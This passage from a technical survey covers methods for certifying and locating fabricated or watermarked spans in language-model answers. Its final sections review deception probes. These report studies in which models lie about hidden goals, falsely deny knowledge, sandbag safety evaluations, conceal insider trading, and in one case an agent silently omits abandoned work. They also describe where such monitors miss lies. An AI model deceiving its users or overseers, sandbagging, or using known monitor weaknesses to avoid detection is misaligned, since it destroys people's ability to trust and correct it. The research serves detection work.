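where $R\setminus I$ contains the tokens of $R$ outside $I$. One of the sets tested consists of exactly the tokens that are really sound. With 95% confidence, the test does not reject it. Every token outside that set is bad, so the minimum cannot exceed the true count. This argument covers all choices of $R$ at once, which is why the reader can choose after seeing the scores.

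A 2,000-token answer has $2^{2000}$ sets, so the method needs a shortcut. He and colleagues found an exact one for their watermark test. They convert each token's pseudorandom number into a bell-curve score and separate its sign from its size. On unmarked text, the sign is a fair coin flip whatever the size. They fit a two-state Markov model to the sizes alone and give each token a weight $q_j$, the estimated probability that it lies in a marked region. For any set, they rank the tokens by weighted size and calculate

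$$\max_k\frac{\text{sum of the first }k\text{ signs}}{\sqrt k},$$

counting each sign as $+1$ or $-1$. If eight of the first nine signs are positive, the value at $k=9$ is $7/3\approx2.3$. The weights never use the signs, so a badly fitting Markov model reduces power but does not invalidate the guarantee.

The shortcut calculates minimum counts for the top-ranked tokens once, then adapts them to any passage. Suppose at least 448 of the 560 top-ranked tokens are marked, and a passage contains 500 of the 560. At most 60 marked tokens can lie outside the passage, so at least 448 − 60 = 388 lie inside.

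The 5,454-token document combined excerpts from a report on a 2017 outage at the software company GitLab with three watermarked analyses by the model Qwen3.5-9B. The model then revised its wording without the watermark, changing at most 3% of tokens. He and colleagues asked for the largest group of top-ranked tokens with at least 80% certified as watermarked. The method returned 560 tokens, all of which were watermarked, but it returned none without the Markov weights.

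Testing passages together also certified many more marked tokens than testing them separately. An automatic search selected three passages with 1,868 tokens in total. Testing them separately certified 41, 23 and 209 marked tokens, or 273 altogether, while testing the combined text certified 674. Even the higher count was conservative, since 97.5% of the tokens were marked.

Short fabrications would gain much less, because each token contributes at most one positive sign, however extreme its score. Ten bad tokens at the top of the ranking would give a standardized total of $10/\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, compared with an expected 5.7 for the citation's actual scores.

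### CountScan and the comparison between methods

Chen's CountScan obtains minimum counts for intervals differently. It adds up the logarithms of the tokens' evidence factors in an interval, then removes the largest one at a time until the total falls below $\ln(n/\alpha)$. The number removed is the minimum count of marked tokens.

For a 2,000-token text at 95% confidence, the threshold is 10.6. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens have p-values of 0.001, and each evidence factor is the average of 1 and $-\ln p$. Each token then adds 1.37, for a total of 13.7. Removing two leaves 11.0 and removing three leaves 9.6, so CountScan certifies at least three. A typical invented token in the running example has a p-value of about 0.036. Ten of those would total only 7.7, which is below the threshold, so CountScan would certify none.

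He and colleagues compared the methods on 100 web texts of 1,024 tokens, each with two 128-token watermarked passages.

| Result | He and colleagues' method | CountScan |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in which the method detected a mark | 96% | 95% |
| Mean certified count in the whole text | 68.4 | 40.7 |
| Mean certified count in the best 256-token window | 26.7 | 28.2 |
| Tokens selected with at least half certified | 114.7 | 0 |

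CountScan tended to certify more tokens than the newer method in short windows and fewer in longer ones. The gap was larger with SynthID, Google's watermark, where average detection was 80% compared with 56%. He and colleagues also adapted an earlier closed-testing method, KJI, which checks counts of positive signs only at preset points in the ranking. With the same weights, the better of the two KJI versions in the main comparison certified 48.7 tokens per text, although it sometimes selected more tokens when the permitted share of errors was small.

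### The assumption fabrication scores do not meet

The guarantee from He and colleagues requires the scores of unmarked tokens to be independent draws from a known distribution, and independent of the marked tokens' scores. Watermark scores nearly meet these conditions, but fabrication scores for clean text can be strongly correlated.

If neighbouring scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.94, their signs agree about 89% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent. If the correlation also falls off geometrically with distance, ten tokens in a row all have positive signs roughly a quarter of the time, compared with once in 1,024 under independence. In the sign test, many of these harmless runs would count as strong evidence of an error. Keeping only one token in every 22 would remove most of the dependence, but more than half of all ten-token spans would then contain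 no tested token.

Closed testing needs only a valid test for every set of tokens, so it works even when token scores are dependent. One option is to scan the output in windows, using a threshold set on clean outputs with their natural autocorrelation. If two non-overlapping windows both exceed the threshold, each contains at least one bad token, for a total of at least two. This lower bound holds for any passage a reader picks, as long as sound tokens in faulty answers score like those in clean answers. But a ten-token fabrication within one window counts only as at least one bad token, so the method is far better for directing a reader to a passage than for measuring how much of it is wrong.

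### Guarantees for prompts and claims

Some methods avoid testing exact token positions by testing larger units. Li and colleagues test whole prompts, sorting the p-values of their four uncertainty scores and flagging the prompt if any p-value is at or below its Benjamini–Yekutieli limit. For a 10% false-positive rate per prompt, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small allowance for the finite calibration set. The four scores measure the same prompt in different ways, so a rejection doesn't show where in an answer the error would be.

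Guarantees for individual claims developed from conformal factuality, a method Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024. It splits an answer into claims, scores the reliability of each, and deletes those that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, all the remaining claims are correct.

To set the threshold, people label the claims in $m$ calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, let $T_i$ be the lowest suspicion score of any false claim, or infinity if there is none. Deleting every claim that scores at least $t$ leaves an error only if $T_i<t$. If new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers, setting $t$ to the $\lfloor\alpha(m+1)\rfloor$-th smallest $T_i$ therefore leaves an error in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them, on average. With 99 calibration answers and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the tenth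 smallest $T_i$.

Conformal factuality limits missed fabrications, whereas the thresholds discussed so far limit false alarms. A scan calibrated on clean outputs may therefore miss most fabrications, while conformal factuality may delete many sound claims. If every answer has one false claim and the detector separates claims as well as the running example separates tokens, a 90% guarantee requires deleting about 30% of sound claims. With three independent false claims per answer, that rises to about half. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that the method still kept most of the original output in their tests at guarantees of 80% to 90%.

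Their method judges each claim separately, which works poorly when one claim depends on another. In 2025 Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues extended it to mathematical reasoning by representing a solution as a graph that shows which steps follow from which. The extended method keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it, so deleting one early step can remove much of the argument after it.

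## How accurately fabricated spans are located in practice

Span detectors try to find the exact words that are wrong, which conformal factuality doesn't need to do because it deletes whole claims. Researchers check the detectors' results against passages marked by hand. Published scores range from almost zero to about 0.9, but much of that range comes from the choice of measure and test set.

### Four measures on one sentence

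Suppose a model writes, "The survey by Lind and Okafor found that the reef lost forty percent of its coral in 2011." The survey exists but has other authors, so an annotator marks "by Lind and Okafor", four of the sentence's 18 words.

A highlighted span is a hit if it contains at least one marked word, and the hit rate is the share of outputs with a hit. Intersection over union (IoU) also penalises missing and extra words. Span F1 combines precision $P$, the marked share of the highlighted text, with recall $R$, the highlighted share of the marked text:

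$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Highlighted words | Hit | IoU | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okafor" | yes | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "survey by Lind and Okafor found" | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The whole sentence | yes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| "in 2011" | no | 0 | 0 |

For a single output, F1 equals $2I/(1+I)$, where $I$ is the IoU, so both measures always rank predictions in the same order. Over many outputs the rankings can differ, because studies on RAGTruth usually pool all the text before calculating F1. If a detector finds all of a 190-token fabrication in one answer and misses a ten-token citation in another, its pooled F1 is 0.97, but the average of the two answers' F1 scores is 0.5.

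Average precision measures the ranking of all the words instead of one highlighted span. For each marked word, take the share of marked words among those ranked at least as high, then average these shares. If a detector ranks "2011" first and the four marked words next, the result is

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac23+\tfrac34+\tfrac45\right)\approx0.68 .$$

A second detector that ranks "Okafor" first and the other three marked words last scores only 0.38. But if each detector highlights just its top-ranked word, only the second finds the error.

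F1 also depends on how much of the text is fabricated. If a share $\pi$ of the text is fabricated, highlighting everything gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. That is 0.11 on RAGTruth, where 5.6% of words are fabricated, and 0.69 on the English part of PsiloQA, another annotated dataset, where 53% are. When Itkin trained the recurrent detector on RAGTruth and tested it on PsiloQA, its AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.634, but its F1 rose from 0.257 to 0.709. F1 scores from different test sets therefore can't show which detector is better.

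### Lowest Span Confidence

The method in *Lowest Span Confidence* joins an answer's tokens into words and gives word $k$ a confidence $q_k$, the mean probability of its tokens. It then averages every pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest average, which gives the answer a risk of

$$-\ln\min_k\frac{q_k+q_{k+1}}{2}.$$

The pair with the lowest average is also the method's guess about where the error is.

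Suppose six words have confidences 0.9, 0.001, 0.8, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.9. The averages of adjacent pairs are 0.45, 0.40, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.48, so the method picks the fourth and fifth words, with a risk of 2.5. The second word has by far the lowest confidence, but it might just be a rare surname, and its neighbours keep both of its pair averages high. Geometric means would pick a pair containing that word instead. On RAGTruth, switching to geometric means lowered the AUROC from 0.587 to 0.383.

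The table shows how well three scores separate faulty answers from sound ones. The first three rows average the AUROC over several models.

| Test data | Lowest word pair | Lowest single token | Perplexity of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of questions with short answers | 0.799 | 0.752 | 0.621 |
| HotpotQA | 0.718 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| FELM (847 open-ended answers) | 0.596 | 0.490 | 0.573 |
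| RAGTruth (899 answers) | 0.587 | 0.428 | 0.473 |

Results are much weaker on the longer answers, and even the AUROC of 0.587 on RAGTruth may overstate the method's accuracy, because it pools tasks with very different error rates and answer lengths. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length from the same task and model, the faulty answer had the higher risk in 52.3% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Two-word windows may also be too short for RAGTruth's errors. Averaging over five neighbouring words raised the AUROC to 0.616, and averaging over whole sentences raised it to 0.671. On the short answers, five-word windows did worse than two-word windows.

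Length inflation affects this score too. At thresholds that caught 80% of wrong short answers, the method flagged 30% of correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest.

The researchers tested how accurately they could locate fabrications, using the 411 RAGTruth answers that contained one. They compared word pairs with single words, single tokens and a fixed-token version, which averages two neighbouring tokens even if both belong to the same word.

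| Unit with the lowest confidence | Top span touches an error | One of the top three does | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 1.0% | 24.5% | 0.0002 | 0.140 |
| Single word | 4.7% | 26.1% | 0.002 | 0.154 |
| Two tokens | 14.8% | 37.7% | 0.014 | 0.162 |
| Two words | 14.3% | 35.5% | 0.014 | 0.173 |

A hit rate of about 15% is roughly what random guessing would achieve. In RAGTruth's test set, about 12% of the tokens in faulty answers are fabricated, assuming faulty answers are about as long as the others. A randomly placed pair would touch an error about 14% of the time, and at least one of three random pairs would do so about 35% of the time. The share of fabricated tokens in these 411 answers may differ somewhat, but the top pair seems to give little or no indication of where the error is. The average precision of 0.173 is slightly better than the 0.12 or so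 expected from a random ranking.

The IoU is low partly because two words can cover only a small part of the errors. A faulty answer has about two spans averaging nine words each, so even two words that always fell inside a span would have an IoU of only about 0.11.

Choosing the single least likely token locates fabricated spans much less accurately than random guessing, so the lowest probabilities must tend to fall outside those spans. They may cluster at the beginning of the answer, where a model can choose between many equally good openings. In one answer, the model invented instructions for baking eggs in an oven, but the method picked the opening words "Based on". Subtracting the average score of clean answers at each position would test this explanation.

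The method sometimes finds the erroneous words. One answer stated that France had opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, when according to the source India had opposed American involvement. The method selected "opposed Indian", which had an average confidence of 0.3%, and ranked the answer at the 99.9th percentile for risk. Perplexity over the whole answer ranked it at only the 39.5th percentile.

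### Why a good ranking can point to the wrong place

A score can rank outputs well if its most extreme value is more extreme in faulty outputs than in clean ones, even if that value occurs far from the error. Suppose that on unfamiliar topics a model always assigns low probability to its first two words, then high probability to the false statement that follows. The probability of the least likely word pair would separate faulty answers from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but that pair would never overlap the error.

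A test on answers known to be faulty also doesn't measure whether the method would have flagged them. *Lowest Span Confidence* picks a pair in every answer, including clean ones, so only a threshold on the risk can limit false alarms. With a threshold that flagged 10% of clean RAGTruth answers, it flagged 9.4% of the faulty answers written with high overall confidence and 14.7% of the rest. If flagging an answer and finding its error were unrelated, the method would do both for only about 2% of faulty answers.

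A high AUROC over tokens doesn't guarantee accurate spans. Itkin's recurrent detector has an AUROC of 0.840 on RAGTruth but a span F1 of 0.394. Under the bell-curve model, with that AUROC and 5.6% of tokens bad, the best threshold on single tokens gives an F1 of about 0.36. The detector in the running example has a higher AUROC of 0.90, but its best F1 would be about 0.20 because only ten of the 2,000 tokens are bad.

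### Attention features and a model of neighbouring labels

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, use a model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. They compute three features for each token: how much attention it receives from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread, and how evenly its own attention is spread over earlier tokens. Doing this for every attention head of Llama-3-8B gives 3,072 numbers per token. Llama-3-8B reads the answers but doesn't write them, so the method also works on text from models whose internals are private.

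A small network turns the features into evidence for each label, and a conditional random field (CRF) then chooses labels for the whole answer together. It picks the sequence $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_t e_t(y_t)+\sum_t A(y_{t-1},y_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the evidence at token $t$ and $A$ favours likely transitions between labels.

The CRF pools evidence across the tokens in a span. If its transition scores matched Itkin's Markov chain for RAGTruth, a single flagged token would need about 7.4 nats of evidence to outweigh the low probability of starting and ending a span. A ten-token span would need about 8.3 nats in total, or 0.83 per token. The running example's detector provides 1.62 nats per invented token, so the CRF would usually find the citation. But it would also mark a false span in roughly one in six clean 2,000-token answers, and more often in longer ones, because the formula doesn't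 adjust for length.

On RAGTruth's test set, Ogasa and Arase's detector scored a token F1 of 0.563 for question answering, 0.553 for texts written from structured data, and 0.427 for news summaries. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B itself to list fabricated spans gave 0.597, 0.504 and 0.416 on the same three tasks. F1 fell sharply for texts with a small share of fabricated tokens, and it was zero for both methods in the group of summaries with the smallest share.

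The detector's recall also depended on the kind of error. In question answering, it found 74% of the tokens in passages that added clearly unsupported information, but only 4% of those in passages that clearly contradicted the source. In texts written from structured data, it found contradictions more often than unsupported additions.

Ogasa and Arase's test includes clean answers, so false flags in them lower the precision. The precision and recall for question answering imply that the detector flagged about 4% of sound tokens, but not how many clean answers it flagged.

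Itkin also tried adding a CRF to the recurrent detector. The AUROC first appeared to drop to 0.666 because Itkin scored tokens by their own evidence $e_t$ and ignored the transitions. It returned to 0.845, the same as without a CRF, when Itkin used each token's probability given the whole sequence. The recurrent network had probably already learned most of what the transitions could add. Itkin's test set also contains clean answers, but neither the token AUROC nor the F1 measures how many of them the detector would flag.

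### A detector trained on span F1

In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to read a source and an answer, reason step by step, and list the fabricated spans. Each attempt's reward is its character-level span F1. When an attempt scores below 0.6, a larger model sometimes points out a faulty reasoning step and asks a leading question without revealing the correct spans. They set the limit at 0.6 to avoid fitting noise in the annotations.

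Dong and colleagues' detector had a span F1 of 0.633 on all 2,700 RAGTruth test answers, compared with 0.589 for LettuceDetect-Large, an earlier detector based on a fine-tuned text encoder. Over ten repeated runs, their detector averaged 3.9 points more than a version trained without the hints, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.6 points.

Dong and colleagues also report precision and recall for whole answers. The last column of this table shows the false-positive rate on clean answers, calculated from those figures.

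| Task | Answers with a fabrication | Span F1 | Faulty answers flagged | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 18% | 0.639 | 67.5% | 3.9% |
| News summaries | 23% | 0.557 | 64.7% | 4.4% |
| Texts from structured data | 64% | 0.660 | 91.9% | 14% |
| All | 35% | 0.633 | 81.9% | 6.0% |

These rates are fairly low, but they are a by-product of training, and the detector has no threshold that would let a user choose them. The reward is 1 for marking nothing in a clean answer and 0 for marking anything in it. Suppose the probability that an answer is faulty is $q$, and the spans marked in a faulty answer earn an average F1 of $F$. Marking them earns $qF$ on average and marking nothing earns $1-q$, so marking pays when

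$$q>\frac{1}{1+F}.$$

For $F=0.6$, the cutoff is 0.625. About 69% of the training answers written from structured data contain a fabrication, so $q$ starts above the cutoff for these answers. This may explain their higher false-positive rate. To guarantee a false-positive rate, one could run the detector several times on each answer, count the runs in which it marks anything, and rank that count among the counts for answers without fabrications.

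This detector has difficulty with a single isolated error, like the one in the running example. Dong and colleagues found that many of the most difficult answers had exactly one fabricated span. They were difficult because the model also marked correct text around the span. The average F1 for these answers was 0.584.

General-purpose models do worse by this measure. In the same comparison, GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, found 71% of the fabricated text in RAGTruth, but only 31% of what it marked was fabricated according to the annotators. Some of that gap may arise because a detector trained on RAGTruth can learn what its annotators tend to mark and where they place boundaries, whereas a general model has only the prompt to guide it.

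### Simple rules in the SemEval-2025 task

SemEval is a series of competitions in language processing. Its 2025 task on fabricated spans covered answers from 38 models in 14 languages. The organisers measured each system's character-level IoU, averaged over answers, and how well the scores it gave to characters correlated with the share of annotators who had marked each one.

Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Local*, compare word perplexities from small models that each specialise in a different language. A false statement about a Spanish king, for instance, should have an unusually high perplexity under the Spanish model. Their method selects every word whose score exceeds

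$$\bar H+\sigma s_H ,$$

where $\bar H$ and $s_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that answer. A language model then expands each selected word into a span.

Measuring scores against the answer's own mean removes differences between topics, but it also removes evidence that the whole answer is unusually suspicious. Tuning on 50 English answers gave $\sigma=0.016$, so the rule selects nearly every word with an above-average score, which is about half the words if the scores follow a bell curve. Unless all the words have the same score, the rule marks at least one word in any answer shorter than about 3,900 words, even if the answer contains no errors. A larger $\sigma$ would select fewer words but would still not give a fixed false-positive rate per answer.

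Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, use a fixed threshold instead, so their method can leave an answer unmarked. They generate 20 more answers to each question and slide a short window along the original answer. A window's score rises when few of the new answers contain similar text, or when the similar passages vary in wording and meaning. They mark windows that score above the threshold, usually 0.6, and merge overlapping ones.

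The table compares the average IoU of both methods with two trivial rules on the same test sets.

| Language | Mark everything | Mark nothing | Creo and colleagues | Vemula and Krishnamurthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Italian | 0.28 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Swedish | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

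Marking the entire output as fabricated scored higher than Creo and colleagues' method in ten languages and Vemula and Krishnamurthy's in three. The stronger systems in SemEval-2025 Task 3 did much better. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) describes one that used external knowledge and reached an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.53.

The trivial rules also show that these test sets are unusual. Marking everything in an answer with a fabrication gives an IoU equal to the fabricated share of its text, so about a third of the text in such answers is fabricated. Marking nothing scores only on clean answers, which make up about 3% of the total (five of 154 in English). A system that marked something in every clean answer would therefore lose almost no score, so a good IoU here is no evidence that a system controls false alarms. Vemula and Krishnamurthy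 acknowledge that their method often marks correct text, and attribute this to noise in the generated answers.

### Annotators disagree about boundaries

Measured accuracy also depends on who marks the spans. Creo and colleagues describe an English answer that annotators could reasonably mark in several ways. The question was what Petra van Staveren, a Dutch swimmer, had won a gold medal for. The answer misspelled her surname and included the claim that she "won a silver medal in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China". She actually won gold in the 100-metre breaststroke in Los Angeles in 1984.

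One annotator might mark the misspelled name, another "silver", a third the six words that give the wrong Games, and a fourth all 15 words, because the answer never names the event. "Silver" and the six words about the Games have an IoU of zero, although both are wrong. The six words and the whole answer have an IoU of 0.4. A detector that exactly matched one careful annotator would still score badly against the others.

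Smaller disagreements also lower IoU substantially when spans are short. If one annotator marks five words and another marks the same five plus the two before them, the IoU is 5/7, or 0.71, which is below *ToolHACE*'s standard of 0.75. The same two-word difference on a 50-word passage gives an IoU of 0.96. Obeso and colleagues largely avoided the problem by marking named entities, whose boundaries are clearer.

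RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of spans, according to Greyling's summary of the dataset, and a third review settled the larger differences. The span figure suggests that a detector with an F1 of 0.63 still has real errors to fix, though it isn't an upper limit on F1, because agreement between annotators is a different quantity and the review removed some of the noise. If detectors reached an F1 of 0.8 or 0.9, further gains might come mostly from imitating the annotators' habits.

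Clearer units and cleaner labels seem to improve accuracy, although the evidence is indirect. Dong and colleagues tested their detector on mathematical solutions in which every step has its own label. They discarded 386 of 1,000 solutions because Claude 4.6 Sonnet disagreed with at least one label. On the remaining 614, the detector was given the boundaries between steps and reached a span F1 of 0.890. About 44% of those steps were wrong, so marking every step as wrong would have scored roughly 0.6. The discarded solutions probably included many of the hardest ones.

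## Deceptive passages

An annotator can look up a fabricated citation and mark its tokens. Deception is harder to annotate because it also depends on what the model knows or intends, which the text may not reveal. Some detectors separate deceptive answers from honest ones very well, but there is little evidence that they can locate the deceptive words within an answer.

### Deception without a false token

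Many researchers look only for lies. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) targets statements that the model believes are false and excludes those that are misleading but true. Even with this narrower target, the text alone may not show whether a statement is a lie. In one of the paper's tests, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. A probe that uses many tokens and layers together distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. An annotator would have to mark the denial as deceptive in one transcript and leave the same words unmarked in the other.

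Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied this problem using questions about hazardous subjects. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same reply 190 times: "I do not know the answer." Of these replies, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. The researchers had built several detectors by comparing activations from honest and deceptive role-play. At the model's middle layer, none of them separated the lies from the honest replies better than a random direction in the activations might.

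Omissions leave even less text to mark. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user asked to add some songs to a Spotify playlist and remove others. The agent made the additions, abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and then reported only the additions. The missing sentence about the removals deceives the user, but it has no token position. Anthropic makes the same point about lie detectors in general, since they score only assertions and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

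A passage can also mislead with true statements. In the American case *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked a witness whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. He answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but he had also held personal accounts.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested whether models can deceive without lying. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. Given two examples and an instruction to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, fewer than the 32 expected from random choice.

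Berger then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and ran them on all the answers. One version took each answer alone as input, and the other took the question followed by the answer. The table gives the share of answers that each probe flagged.

| Model | Input to the probe | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Answer alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
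| Llama | Question and answer | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | Answer alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Question and answer | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | Answer alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Question and answer | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Without the question, the probes flagged about half of the misleading answers and about four in five lies. Including the question helped, perhaps partly because some misleading answers don't address it. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats describes the prey of African predators. A probe could learn to detect the change of subject without detecting deception. The false-positive rates, 5% to 28% of honest answers, are also far too high for routine monitoring.

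### Good detection from weak token scores

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained linear probes on two datasets, one of simple role-playing scenarios and one of factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each pair in the second dataset repeats one factual statement as the model's reply, such as a statement that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Only the instruction changes, so any difference in the activations must come from it. The probe is not given the last five tokens, so the text stops before it becomes clearly true or false.

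The detector judges a response by averaging the probe's scores over the response's tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on cases including ones where Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

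The scores of individual tokens are much harder to use. In some responses they swing between honest and deceptive from word to word, and in others they are high almost everywhere, so a reader can't tell from them which sentence contains the lie.

A detector can classify whole responses well even when its scores for individual tokens are weak. Suppose deception raises every score in a 100-token response by 0.3 standard deviations, and the scores are independent. A single token's score has an AUROC of 0.58. The average over the response is three of its own standard deviations above its mean for honest responses, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

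The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer about insider trading is a harder test, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe sometimes reacts to the topic of deception instead of the intent to deceive. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each of their test settings. None of the six detectors they compared this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. They used different detectors and test sets, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one, but it is a severe case of the problem of calibrating on one kind of clean text and testing on another.

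In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on straightforward lies and tested them on false denials of hazardous knowledge. Five types of probe had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the false denials. No pooling rule can correct scores that are reversed in this way. A probe trained on the same kind of denial reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain a usable signal. Moustafa and colleagues also trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and no type of training lie was best on every test set.

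### Why the scores are diffuse

One explanation is the way the probe was trained. Every token of a reply in the instructed pairs has the same label, so the probe isn't trained to single out particular words. It may also have learned accidental features of the training data. The competing explanation is that the scores are accurate because the model is in a deceptive state throughout the answer.

If the second explanation were right, probes trained on different data should produce similar patterns on the same response. The role-playing and instructed-pair probes appear to produce different patterns. This is evidence against a shared state, but it isn't strong, because two imperfect probes could add different errors to the same real signal.

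Other results fit the state explanation better. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and measured what accounted for the variation in their performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of it, the choice of facts for 2.5%, and the choice of response tokens for 0.6%. They conclude that these probes detect intent more than content. An intention to deceive could plausibly affect every token, including those in true sentences.

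The signal might also reflect the situation more than any intention. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) studied replies that began with unsafe text supplied by the researchers. The subject area of the prompt could be predicted almost perfectly from Llama-3.1-8B's activations (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. A score that stays high throughout an answer may therefore just mean that the conversation is about something suspicious.

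A small, informal experiment tested the training explanation directly. It started with about 500 simple questions, each with correct and incorrect answers. One incorrect answer named London, on the Seine, as the capital of France. Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the exact false tokens, but this produced usable labels for only about 100 question-answer pairs. A logistic regression then learned to classify single tokens from the activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

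On the held-out fifth of these pairs, the probe mostly highlighted only the word that was wrong. Probes trained on average activations or on the last token gave much more diffuse scores. The token-level probe still had trouble with names that spanned several tokens, and it did not transfer reliably to statements in another format. The held-out examples were also used to choose the probe's settings, so the results probably overstate its performance somewhat.

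This shows that a linear probe can produce sharp scores when its labels are sharp. But Claude wrote the answers, so Qwen had no intention to deceive. The probe learned to find false words, which is again fabrication detection. Nobody could supply the same kind of labels for a denial that is a lie from one model and honest from another.

### How an AUROC of 0.979 can go with 18.9% power

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector on agents that use tools to carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. Some tasks put the agent under pressure with, for example, a broken file or a competing instruction. An automated judge compared the agent's reports with the record of what it had done and looked for three kinds of deception: falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment and equivocation.

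The probe reads the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes transcripts written by other models. The probe's training data included real transcripts and synthetic dialogues with the deceptive turns and text spans labeled. A transcript's score is its highest token score. On 332 transcripts from Gemini models, 37 of which contained falsification, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979.

| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Falsification cases caught |
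|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

These results are compatible because AUROC averages power over all false-positive rates, and the strictest thresholds contribute very little to that average. An AUROC of 0.979 leaves a total loss of 0.021. A threshold that misses 81.1% of cases can fit within that loss, provided that it flags no more than

$$\frac{0.021}{0.811}\approx 2.6\%$$

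of the other transcripts. Seven or so high-scoring transcripts among the 295 without falsification would be enough to ruin power at that threshold, while the ranking remained excellent everywhere else.

The false-positive rate is also measured per turn, while the AUROC and the power are measured per transcript, and transcripts averaged about 16 turns. If the AUROC is computed by ranking transcripts on the same highest token score, at most 2.6% of clean transcripts can be flagged, but a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% if false alarms were independent. Either the false alarms cluster in a few transcripts, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold differ from those in the test.

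With 37 cases, the 95% interval for the 18.9% figure runs from about 8% to 35%. Power rises from about a fifth to 100% as the permitted rate goes from 1% to 5%, so many deceptive transcripts must score just below the strict threshold. A small shift in the scores could change the power greatly.

The test counts a case as caught wherever in the transcript the highest score falls, so it doesn't measure how well the probe locates the deceptive passage. The probe may also be detecting contradictions rather than intent. A falsified claim contradicts the record, and GLM-4.7-Flash can read most of that record, so the task is similar to checking an answer against a source text. Adding concealment and equivocation brought in only two more cases, too few to show whether the method can detect omissions.

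### The same change of format with opposite effects

When a signal is diffuse, the choice of tokens to average can matter unexpectedly. An experiment from September 2026 trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B activations from 287 role-playing examples and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, some of which were deliberately poor. One probe averaged activations over the whole response, and another averaged them over the last four tokens. The experiment then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer.

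| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original responses | AUROC on the fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Neither detector was useful, since three of the four AUROCs were below 0.5 and the fourth was slightly above it. But someone who used only one pooling rule could have concluded that the fixed format helps or that it hurts, depending on the rule.

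The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so both the pooling and the probe changed. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had helped determine whether a response counted as deceptive, and it always put the answer near the end. The main result comes from one small model, which had not written the responses. A question's source dataset alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.946, so the probes may have used the dataset as a cue.

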